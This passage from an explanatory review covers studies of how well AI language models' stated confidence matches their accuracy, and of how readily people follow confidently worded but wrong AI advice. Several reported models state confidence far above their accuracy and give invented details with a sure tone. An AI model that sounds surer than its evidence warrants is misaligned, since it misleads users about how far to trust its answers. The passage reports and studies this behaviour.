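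The people who could buy results divided similarly, with buyers following accurate advisers and non-buyers following confident ones. Non-buyers also appeared to prefer wrong advisers, but that could be chance. Because participants chose whether to buy, buyers may have been more careful people to begin with. However, the researchers assigned the advisers at random, and people with a sure adviser bought results for an average of 0.6 of the five photographs, compared with 1.6 for people with an unsure one. People checked least when they were following the advice most closely, which is when an undetected error would do the most damage. Sah and MacCoun (2011), in *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, conclude that people care more about calibration than confidence but fall back on confidence when calibration is costly to judge.

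Price and Stone's students liked the overconfident adviser despite seeing the results, perhaps because his overconfidence was hard to detect. Sah and colleagues point out that the two advisers always predicted the same direction and were right on 18 of the 24 stocks. The overconfident one differed only in stating probabilities 15 points more extreme. A student who compared the advisers one stock at a time would have found him closer to the truth 18 times and further from it six times. To detect his overconfidence, a student had to add up his stated probabilities and compare the total with the number he got right. The students also had no money at stake.

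An adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row is much easier to recognise as overconfident than one who claims 90% and is right 75% of the time. A calibrated adviser who was 95% sure each time would have such a run about three times in ten million. So these experiments show that people penalise blatant overconfidence, but not whether they would notice the smaller discrepancy.

### Learning to discount an overconfident AI

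Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to reinterpret a miscalibrated source's stated confidence rather than just distrust it. On each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were actually equally common, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

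The simulated AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task. The versions differed in the confidence it reported.

| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Participants' accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
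| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the first ten trials, people facing the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and still recognised 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with two quantities, a baseline of trust (*b*) and a sensitivity to confidence (*w*). If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance that the user gives it of being right, then:

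log-odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × log-odds of *c*

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 10% becomes about −2.2. A user with *b* at 0 and *w* at 1 accepts the AI's probabilities unchanged. Raising *b* makes the user more trusting at every level of confidence. Raising *w* makes the user react more strongly to differences in confidence. If *w* is negative, the user trusts the AI less when it is more confident.

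After each trial, the user's error is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus *v*, and *b* and *w* both shift to reduce it. For example, people facing the overconfident AI began with *b* at about 0.62, so they gave a 50% claim a 65% chance of being right. If the claim is wrong, the error is −0.65. At the average learning rate the researchers estimated for this case, *b* falls to 0.32, and the user gives the next 50% claim a 58% chance. Errors change *w* more when the stated confidence is far from 50%, so *w* rises after a confident success and falls after a confident mistake.

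By the end, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. When the AI stated 50% confidence in a claim, these users gave the claim a 13% chance of being right. When it stated 90% confidence, they gave the claim a 99% chance. They had learned well how accurate the AI was at each confidence level, because its 50% claims were almost always wrong and its 90% claims were almost always right.

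This helps explain why they learned so quickly. Like Cleo in the earlier example, the AI was overconfident, but its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well. Participants only had to change how confident the AI had to be before they believed it, and someone who knew the best cut-off would have been right 97% of the time. With a source like Eli, who sounds almost as sure when he is wrong as when he is right, people can't learn from experience which of his confident claims to reject.

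Participants had more trouble learning to use the reversed AI, which was more confident when it was wrong. With this version, 44% of them got at most 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. Those who failed had mostly stopped relying on the AI's confidence, since their sensitivity to it ended near zero, but they hadn't started to treat high confidence as a sign of error. In the model, participants who succeeded adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times faster after the AI's mistakes than those who failed. This doesn't explain why they succeeded, because people who learned were bound to have faster learning rates.

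Koriat's misleading questions also reverse the link between confidence and accuracy, and they would be even harder to learn from. The link was reversed on every trial with the AI here, but with a real source it is reversed on some questions and reliable on others, usually with no sign of when it is reversed.

In the model, users learn only from the error, which they can't calculate without knowing whether the AI was right. Without feedback, *b* and *w* don't change, and the user keeps giving 50% claims a 65% chance of being right, however many they see. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder.

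### Checking one answer in twenty

On an intellective task, discussion itself provides much of the feedback. When a member demonstrates the right answer, everyone can see who was wrong and recall how sure that person sounded. Judgmental tasks lack this feedback, so the group can neither correct a confident mistake on the spot nor easily learn from it. Sah and colleagues mention political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too far in the future to score.

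Li and Steyvers's participants saw 50 scored answers, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes. A user who could check only one in twenty of an AI system's answers would need 1,000 answers to check 50, which would take 20 weeks at ten answers per working day.

Ordinary overconfidence may take longer to detect than the kind in that experiment. Suppose a system always claims to be 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time, and its user notices one in 20 of its mistakes. The user will then notice a mistake about once in every 67 answers. The first one is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the user would still notice a mistake about once in every 200 answers if the system really were right 90% of the time. The user has to count mistakes until there are too many to blame on bad luck.

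The table shows how long this takes if the user wants at most a 5% chance of judging a calibrated system to be overconfident and at least an 80% chance of detecting an overconfident one.

| How often it is right when it claims 90% | Answers to check | Mistakes needed to condemn it | Total answers, with one in twenty checked | Time at ten answers a working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 3 | 160 | 3 weeks |
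| 70% | 25 | 6 | 500 | 10 weeks |
| 80% | 78 | 13 | 1,560 | 31 weeks |

Users take roughly three times as long to detect overconfidence when the gap between claimed and actual accuracy is 10 points instead of 20. Meanwhile, they act on the answers. In the ten weeks it takes to detect the overconfidence of the system that is right 70% of the time, it gives about 150 wrong answers, and the user learns of seven or eight of them.

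These figures are optimistic because they assume that the user picks answers to check at random, keeps a tally and uses a system that doesn't change in the meantime. In Sah and colleagues' study, participants bought results for confident advisers only 40% as often as for unsure ones. If the user neglects confident answers to the same degree, and so checks only one in fifty, the ten weeks become 25.

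Slow answers stretch the wait much further. Someone who makes one inflation forecast a year needs 25 years to produce 25 scored forecasts.

Users can shorten the wait by pooling their checks. If twenty colleagues use the same system and record what it claimed and how each checked answer turned out, together they would have 25 checked answers after receiving only 25 answers each. Pooling can't help with questions whose answers nobody ever checks. For those, users can look at the system's record on similar questions, as suggested earlier, but that record is a safe guide only if the system is no more overconfident on the questions they can't check.

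## How well does an AI system's stated confidence match its accuracy?

The match depends on the model and the question. Some of the strongest language models of late 2026 state less confidence than their accuracy warrants on questions they usually get right. Other current models state confidence tens of percentage points above their accuracy, and even a leading model can be this overconfident on problems at the edge of its ability. Most models are somewhat more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but the wording of their answers often doesn't show the difference.

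### Four signals of confidence

Suppose someone asks a language model when two countries signed an obscure treaty, and it answers, "They signed it in 1887." How confident is the model in that date?

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. If it answers a question with "1887", its developers can look up the probability it gave that answer, which might be 60%. Most users can't, because companies often hide these probabilities, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* Users can instead ask the question ten times and count how often the answer is 1887, though this costs ten times as much. They can also ask the model how confident it is, and it may write "95%". Or they can go by the wording, which may sound certain.

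These signals can differ because they measure different things. A token probability applies to particular words rather than to a claim. If a model might write either "1887" or "in 1887", it splits its probability between the two, so the probability of each understates its confidence in the date. To correct for this, researchers collect several answers and group those with the same meaning. But agreement among the answers shows only that the model is consistent. If its training data repeat a popular mistake, it may give the same wrong date every time, just as people with the same misleading mental map wrongly agree that Lima is west of Miami.

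When a model answers "1887" and states 95% confidence, it generates both as text, and nothing forces the 95% to match the probability it assigned to "1887". Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that token probabilities only partly explained the confidence of three models. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several models on US medical exam questions. The models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were high more often for right answers than for wrong ones. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), such differences between stated confidence and token probabilities help explain why studies disagree about whether models can assess their own knowledge.

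Tao and colleagues compared all four signals on the same factual questions. The table shows their results on two sets of questions for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The discrimination score is how often a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one; chance is again 50%.

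| Signal | Calibration gap, SimpleQA | Discrimination, SimpleQA | Calibration gap, PopQA | Discrimination, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 69 points | 71% | 32 points | 81% |
| Agreement across answers | 34 points | 78% | 22 points | 78% |
| Stated number | 56 points | 73% | 31 points | 74% |
| Wording | 66 points | 47% | 27 points | 68% |
| Wording, when told to hedge | 63 points | 56% | 25 points | 72% |

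On SimpleQA, the model's ordinary wording was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its other signals separated them fairly well. The model therefore had useful information about its own accuracy that its wording didn't convey to readers.

### Overconfidence in models up to 2025

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models program-generated yes-or-no questions whose answers were unlikely to be in the training data. All five models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy, by between 20 points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 points (GPT-3.5). Average confidence was similar across the models even though accuracy differed widely, so a user couldn't have identified the most accurate model by comparing their stated confidence.

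People who answered some of the same questions got 66% right and were 70% confident on average. In about a third of their answers, they said they had only a 50:50 chance of being right. The models rarely stated confidence that low, but when GPT-4o or o1 stated ten points less confidence, its accuracy was about 25 points lower.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, found a smaller difference between chatbots and people. They compared the two on football results, Academy Awards, factual questions and a game of identifying drawings. In the football study, ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 people predicted games from the 2023 season. ChatGPT estimated it would get 67% right and got 66%, while Bard estimated 66% and got 57%. People estimated 59% and got 61%. But ChatGPT made only nine weekly sets of predictions, so its near-perfect calibration may be partly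 due to luck.

People and chatbots differed more clearly when Cash and colleagues asked them to estimate their scores again after finishing a task. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that people typically moved their estimates closer to the truth. Someone who had expected 18 right answers and got 15 might then guess 16. The chatbots didn't adjust and, if anything, became more overconfident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

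In the football study, people gave their second estimates before any of the games had been played, so they could not have learned from their results. They seem to have adjusted by noticing how the task had gone, for example how easily answers came to mind. Cash and colleagues argue that chatbots lack such feelings. The football study could not test whether a chatbot would adjust after seeing its actual score.

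In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school entrance exam, where they averaged 59% correct. People show the same "hard-easy effect", which arises when confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

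Stated confidence matched accuracy more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, than in ordinary chat models. On one set of questions about how long people live, the reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy.

### The models of 2026

The 20-to-60-point range in these studies describes an earlier generation of models, which stronger ones have since overtaken. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested several models from late 2026 on questions about satellite images. Some questions required a calculation from recorded data, and others required a map.

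| Model | Discrimination | Stated confidence, calculation | Correct, calculation | Stated confidence, map | Correct, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 71% | 96% | 62% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79% | 71% | 94% | 63% | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 90% | 95% | 84% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 88% | 95% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 78% | 79% | 55% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 66% |

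The first four models all understated their accuracy, the Claude models by 16 to 25 points. This is safer than overconfidence, but a user who took the numbers literally would double-check many correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, behaved more like the models in the earlier studies. Its confidence barely fell on the map questions, although its accuracy fell by 26 points.

The hard-easy effect, in which people are underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, may not fully explain the underconfidence of the leading models, which found these questions easy. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on a harder task, naming the author of an unsigned text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 17% of the time and stated 15% confidence on average, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was right 15% of the time and stated 22%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time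 and stated 43%. So some current models can recognise that a task is too hard for them, but others tested on the same texts can't.

Models that state similar confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values off charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight models overconfident on exam questions with images, by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by as much as 60 for another model.

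On some tests, the best AI models now score about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, although one volunteer can't represent people in general. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

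A leading model can still be far too confident about its ability to solve research mathematics problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance on each. They later excluded 13, mostly because the problems had already been solved or were badly stated. On the other 87, the model's estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%).

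| Stated chance of solving the problem | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The estimates were far too high but still useful for choosing what to work on. About 71% of the time, a problem the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because someone who makes noisy estimates for many problems and keeps only the high ones will mostly keep overestimates.

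The model was also predicting its success before it tried. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models instead stated their confidence while writing proofs in theoretical computer science, and they were much better calibrated. At the same reasoning setting, the typical gap between confidence and the share of accepted proofs fell from 19 points for GPT-5.5 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was 2 points for Claude Opus 4.8, but graders accepted only about 2% of its proofs. With that acceptance rate, a model could state 2% confidence every time and be almost perfectly calibrated, but, as with Ann in the earlier example, its confidence would not show which proofs to trust.

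Confidence is least helpful when a question contains a misleading clue. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short essays on happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal essay. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, below the one in three expected from guessing, but its average confidence was 88%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 63% right with an average confidence of 64%. For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher for wrong answers. Lee used only three essays and chose them to mislead, so the results show that models, like the people Koriat studied, can be more confident when they are wrong, but not how often this happens.

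I think calibration has improved among the leading models, especially on questions with short factual or calculated answers. The evidence that discrimination has improved is weaker. The leading models' scores of 78% to 84% on satellite images look a little better than the 73% and 74% for gpt-oss-120b's stated numbers in 2025, but the questions were too different for a fair comparison.

### How much can readers learn from "probably"?

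These measurements of late-2026 models all used stated numbers. They don't tell us whether the wording that users ordinarily see has improved too.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedging phrases consistently, even if not as people do. A model might write "perhaps" when it is 90% sure, which would be odd but harmless if readers could learn what the model meant by the word. For each phrase, Liu and Cohan averaged how well the model's repeated answers agreed with the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average applied to new questions.

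For GPT-5, the average was off by 11 points on questions from the same task and by 26 on questions from other tasks. A reader who learned what its "probably" meant in one subject would often misjudge it in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by only 8 and 12 points, but the agreement behind its different phrases was nearly the same, which makes the small errors less impressive. The ranking of each model's phrases was fairly consistent across tasks, but for most models this depended heavily on the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. With unhedged sentences removed, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

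Models and people also attach different probabilities to the same words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled people's ratings of 115 phrases and found that models often use words like "possible" at higher confidence than people do. The human ratings of a model's phrases usually predicted its accuracy better than chance, but they did worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of mathematics problems. Predictions improved when the researchers assigned each phrase a probability based on the model's own record.

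An AI system can be more overconfident when it states its confidence in numbers than when it uses words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found this with Qwen3-4B, a small model. They told it, for example, that a pencil was in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and asked whether it was in the blue one, which the evidence doesn't settle. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. On that scale, it nearly always chose 5, the highest rating. The study tested only this model, with its reasoning mode switched off, so larger models may behave differently.

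### Why models sound sure

In the first stage of training, developers teach a model to predict text, which rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose 70% of the texts that date a treaty give 1887 and 30% give 1889. The model scores best on average if it gives 1887 a probability of 70%.

Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers. If 1887 earns a reward 70% of the time, the model earns the most by always answering 1887. Its probability for that answer can then approach 100%, although it has no more evidence than before. Lee, Xie and others found in 2026 that training on example texts tends to leave models calibrated, while several methods of training on rewards make them overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that training on human feedback distorts models' internal probabilities.

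The way answers are scored can add to the problem. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right should guess. If a wrong answer instead scores minus one, guessing loses 0.4 points on average, and the model should answer "I don't know." Human raters may also reward a confident tone. If they share the preference of Price and Stone's students for the overconfident adviser, training on their ratings will make models sound overconfident too. This is plausible, but the students were judging stock forecasts, not chatbot answers.

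Imitation of human writing is a weaker explanation for the models' overconfidence. Sun and colleagues note that models learn from what people write and so may pick up their overconfidence. Yet the people in their study were overconfident by only four points, far less than any of the models. People may sound more confident in writing than when they rate their own confidence, but something else probably contributes to the gap.

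Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for the source of Qwen3-4B's assertive wording and found a small set of internal features that became active when the model expressed uncertainty. When they suppressed 20 of these features, the model stopped hedging, even where it had hedged correctly before. Strengthening the same features corrected the wording of 32 of its 34 overconfident answers. Suppressing the features most associated with certainty changed nothing. The model seems to express certainty by default and to hedge only when something overrides that default. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced the default.

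Training can also make models hedge better. Tao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with about eight billion parameters on suitably hedged answers. Afterward, the confidence expressed in its wording matched its accuracy more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### The cues that a human speaker gives

Oppenheimer, one of Cash's co-authors, told Bittel that a listener can notice when he furrows his brow or takes a long time to answer, but that AI gives fewer such cues. The lack of voice and facial expression in a chatbot's written answers may not matter much in itself, since the pairs in Pulford and colleagues' shape experiment did about as well by text. But those pairs could still notice who proposed an answer first. That cue is mostly missing with a chatbot, because it proposes an answer to almost every question.

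People's manner also tends to change with the subject. An accountant who speaks fluently about tax may become vague when a client asks about a rash. A chatbot can write about both with the same fluency and tone. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) found that models rarely hedged unless told to. For 5 of the 11 models, answers with a fairly confident tone were right less often than answers with a fairly doubtful one. Those models are old, but Tao and colleagues found in 2025 that the ordinary wording of most leading models, including GPT-5, was still a poor guide to accuracy.

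### Questions without an answer key

To measure calibration, researchers need to know which answers are right, so most tests use questions with agreed answers. Many of these answers can also be demonstrated, for example by a calculation or a proof. Test-makers tend to leave out questions that experts disagree on, which are often the ones that groups meet to discuss.

A few of the tests come closer to judgmental tasks. The football predictions were real forecasts, but the chatbots that made them date from 2023. Michael and colleagues' questions about lifespan also come close, because nobody can know when a particular person will die, though official life tables give the true odds. The reasoning models were well calibrated on these questions overall. But when the guess had to fall within a year of the actual age at death, the 11 models' average stated confidence was 34%, while the true chance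 of being right was about 10%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that a model couldn't answer from what it knew, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models often stated 25%, the chance of guessing one option in four, and were right more often than that. Inflation forecasts offer no such obvious fallback, so caution about the kiosk doesn't tell us how a model will behave when it has some relevant evidence but not enough.

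Researchers can score a model's forecast once the outcome is known. Checking its confidence would be harder if a jury asked whether a defendant fired the gun and the model answered "85%". Researchers could ask again to see whether it gave the same number. They could also test it on old cases in which later evidence, such as DNA, settled the matter, though the model might be more overconfident on cases without such evidence.

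## Do people follow AI advice that is confidently stated but wrong?

People often follow confidently stated but wrong AI advice, even on puzzles where a few seconds of arithmetic would expose the mistake. But experienced quiz players who settled on their own answer before seeing the AI's rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It is much less clear how much the confident wording contributes, because nearly all the wrong advice in the main experiments sounded confident. The evidence mostly compares people who had such advice with people who had none.

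### What group research predicts

If people treat an AI system the way they treat a confident colleague, they would probably defer to it more the more confidently it states an answer. Wrong advice would likely do the most harm when users can't check it, since groups seem worse at rejecting a confident mistake when nobody can prove it wrong. Users who never learn which answers were wrong would probably also keep deferring, as people did when they guessed strangers' weights and couldn't see the results.

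These effects could be different when the adviser is an AI rather than a colleague, because an AI shows little of the hesitation that users could take as a sign to be careful.

Overruling a colleague can also cause friction, which may be one reason partners treat each other's opinions as almost equally good. Ignoring a chatbot causes no such friction, which should make its wrong advice easier to reject. But people also don't lose status by deferring to a chatbot, so overall they could be either more or less likely to follow its wrong advice than a colleague's.

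An AI system earns no commission, so its users have less reason to suspect a bluff than a used-car dealer's customers do. But it also has no reputation among friends or colleagues to protect, and the company that built it may profit if its answers sound impressive.

In the student groups that solved the Linda puzzle, a member who understood it could explain it to the others. Someone using a chatbot alone doesn't have that help, so they have to find the right answer themselves and then trust it over the chatbot's.

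### Film questions that an AI gets wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people in five experiments the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong.

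The model's answers sounded confident and often included invented details. When the model was asked which animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in the Asterix stories, its answer was a boar, with the added claim that this was a recurring feature of the series. The researchers accepted a sea monster, griffin, dragon or bird as correct.

In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with AI declined only 3%. Across all the conditions without payment for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In another experiment, average confidence was 30% without AI and 76% with it. These figures come from different samples, and the people who rated their confidence declined only 17% of the questions when they had no AI, perhaps because having to give a rating encouraged them to guess.

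People got fewer questions right with the AI than before. If they had used it only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", they would have got as many right as before, so some of them must have dropped correct answers or never looked for them.

It also made them much more overconfident. In the experiment with confidence ratings, unpaid people without AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right. Those with AI were 76% confident and got 10% right.

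Participants with AI scored about what we would expect if they copied nearly every answer. In four of the experiments, the researchers showed one of three prepared AI answers to each question. By the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 prepared answers was right (the turtle is green) and another was partly right (white football shirts, but with the wrong trim). Someone who copied every answer would score about 6%, or 11% if the marker accepted the answer about the shirts. In the three experiments that also tested payment, unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

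### Paying people to be right

In those three experiments, the researchers offered some participants ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know".

| How the AI's advice appeared | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
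| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI somewhat more careful. They answered five to seven percentage points more of the questions correctly, and they asked for advice less often in the experiments where they had to request it. In the first of these experiments, they asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions when paid and 5.4 when unpaid. But even when paid, people with AI declined to answer at most 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for paid people without AI.

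People were still much less cautious than the payment rule warranted. In the experiment with reminders, the average person would have lost about 36 cents under that rule over six questions with AI, and about 3 cents without it. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

The researchers expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no clear sign of this. AI sharply reduced how often people declined, whether or not they were paid, and whether they asked for advice or saw it automatically, as with the AI summaries above search results.

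### What the film questions don't measure

The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't measure AI's average effect. People score higher by copying an AI whenever the AI is right more often than they are, and these people were right only 27.5% of the time on their own. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right.

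Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who were reluctant to say "I don't know" can't have been sensibly delegating to the AI, because its advice was usually wrong. This is too strong, because the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would usually get wrong. Their 76% confidence would have been about right for an AI that answers three in four film questions correctly. They may have made a reasonable guess about AI in general and applied it where it didn't hold. If so, the harm is the same, but the remedy would be to help people recognise when an AI is likely to be wrong, rather than to make them trust AI less in general.

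The experiments also didn't vary how confident the advice sounded. All the advice was stated plainly, with at most an occasional "typically" or "often", so we can't tell whether people would have said "I don't know" more often if the AI had told them it was unsure about the boar.

### Puzzles that people could have checked

People had no quick way to check a detail from a film they half remembered, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much the same deference on questions with demonstrable answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried seven puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could choose to consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It always presented the wrong answers confidently.

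In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had the chatbot opened it on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time and its right answers 93% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

| First experiment | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
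| Chatbot set to be right | 71% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 32% |

The chatbot still helped a little overall, although it was wrong about half the time. Accuracy averaged about 51% across its right and wrong versions, slightly higher than without it. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65%. Their confidence didn't fall reliably as they received more wrong answers, which fits the prediction that people keep deferring when they get no feedback.

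The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given its wrong answer anyway. People without it got more than half the puzzles wrong. Having a chatbot that was set to be wrong lowered accuracy by about 14 points, but people opened it on only 53% of those puzzles. If it had no effect when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they opened it. So when people opened a wrong chatbot, they ended up with its answer about 80% of the time, but it made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right about 27% of the time.

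The effect is still large. If the people who opened the chatbot would otherwise have solved 46% of the puzzles, as those without a chatbot did, it reduced their number of right answers by more than half.

### Why people didn't check

People can follow wrong advice even when the correct answer is demonstrable, because someone still has to demonstrate it. If a chatbot says that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs ten cents, you could find the error in seconds, but only if you think to check, and nothing in a confident answer prompts you to.

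In the second experiment, people followed 75% of the wrong answers they saw when they had no time limit and 72% when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, so shortage of time doesn't explain why they followed them. Ability probably explains some of it. Across the three experiments, people were more vulnerable to the chatbot's mistakes if they did worse on a short reasoning test or trusted AI more. As with the strategy game described earlier, an answer can be provable but still hard for a particular person to check.

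The chatbot's wrong answers also matched people's first impressions. Someone who thinks "ten cents" and then reads it in the chatbot's answer sees two sources agree on the same mistake. Agreement made Koriat's pairs more confident too, whether they were right or wrong. An odd wrong answer, such as 37 cents, might have prompted more checking.

People could also have checked more but saw little reason to. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

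| Third experiment | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after opening it | 20% | 42% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Solved the puzzle, no chatbot | 42% | 64% |

Payment and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, but the experiment can't show which had more effect. People also became better at solving puzzles on their own, so a wrong chatbot still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with having no chatbot. Without payment and feedback, it lowered accuracy by 12 points. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm.

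People in this experiment were as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right, so they could not use their confidence to tell when it was wrong.

### Does it help to answer first?

In Trouche and colleagues' study, no student gave up a right answer after reading a printed argument for a wrong one, but these students had solved the puzzle before they saw the argument. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle, so many of them may never have reached an answer of their own.

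This explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The students read an argument from an earlier participant, while Shaw and Nave's participants consulted an AI that they might expect to be good at puzzles. Answering first also doesn't always stop people from following a confident adviser. Sah and colleagues' participants made their own estimates first, but those who never saw the results moved nearly all the way towards the estimates of a confident adviser who they believed had a better photograph. Someone who thinks an AI knows much more than they do may give up a first answer just as readily.

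People's first answers may protect them best from wrong advice when they have reasons for those answers. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs five cents can explain why ten cents is wrong, but someone who only guessed that the turtle is brown has no argument against yellow.

### Quiz teams that rarely gave up a right answer

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel?*, studied what happens when people do answer first. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On one kind of question, the players agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The players could keep their answer, switch to one of the AIs' answers or come up with a new one.

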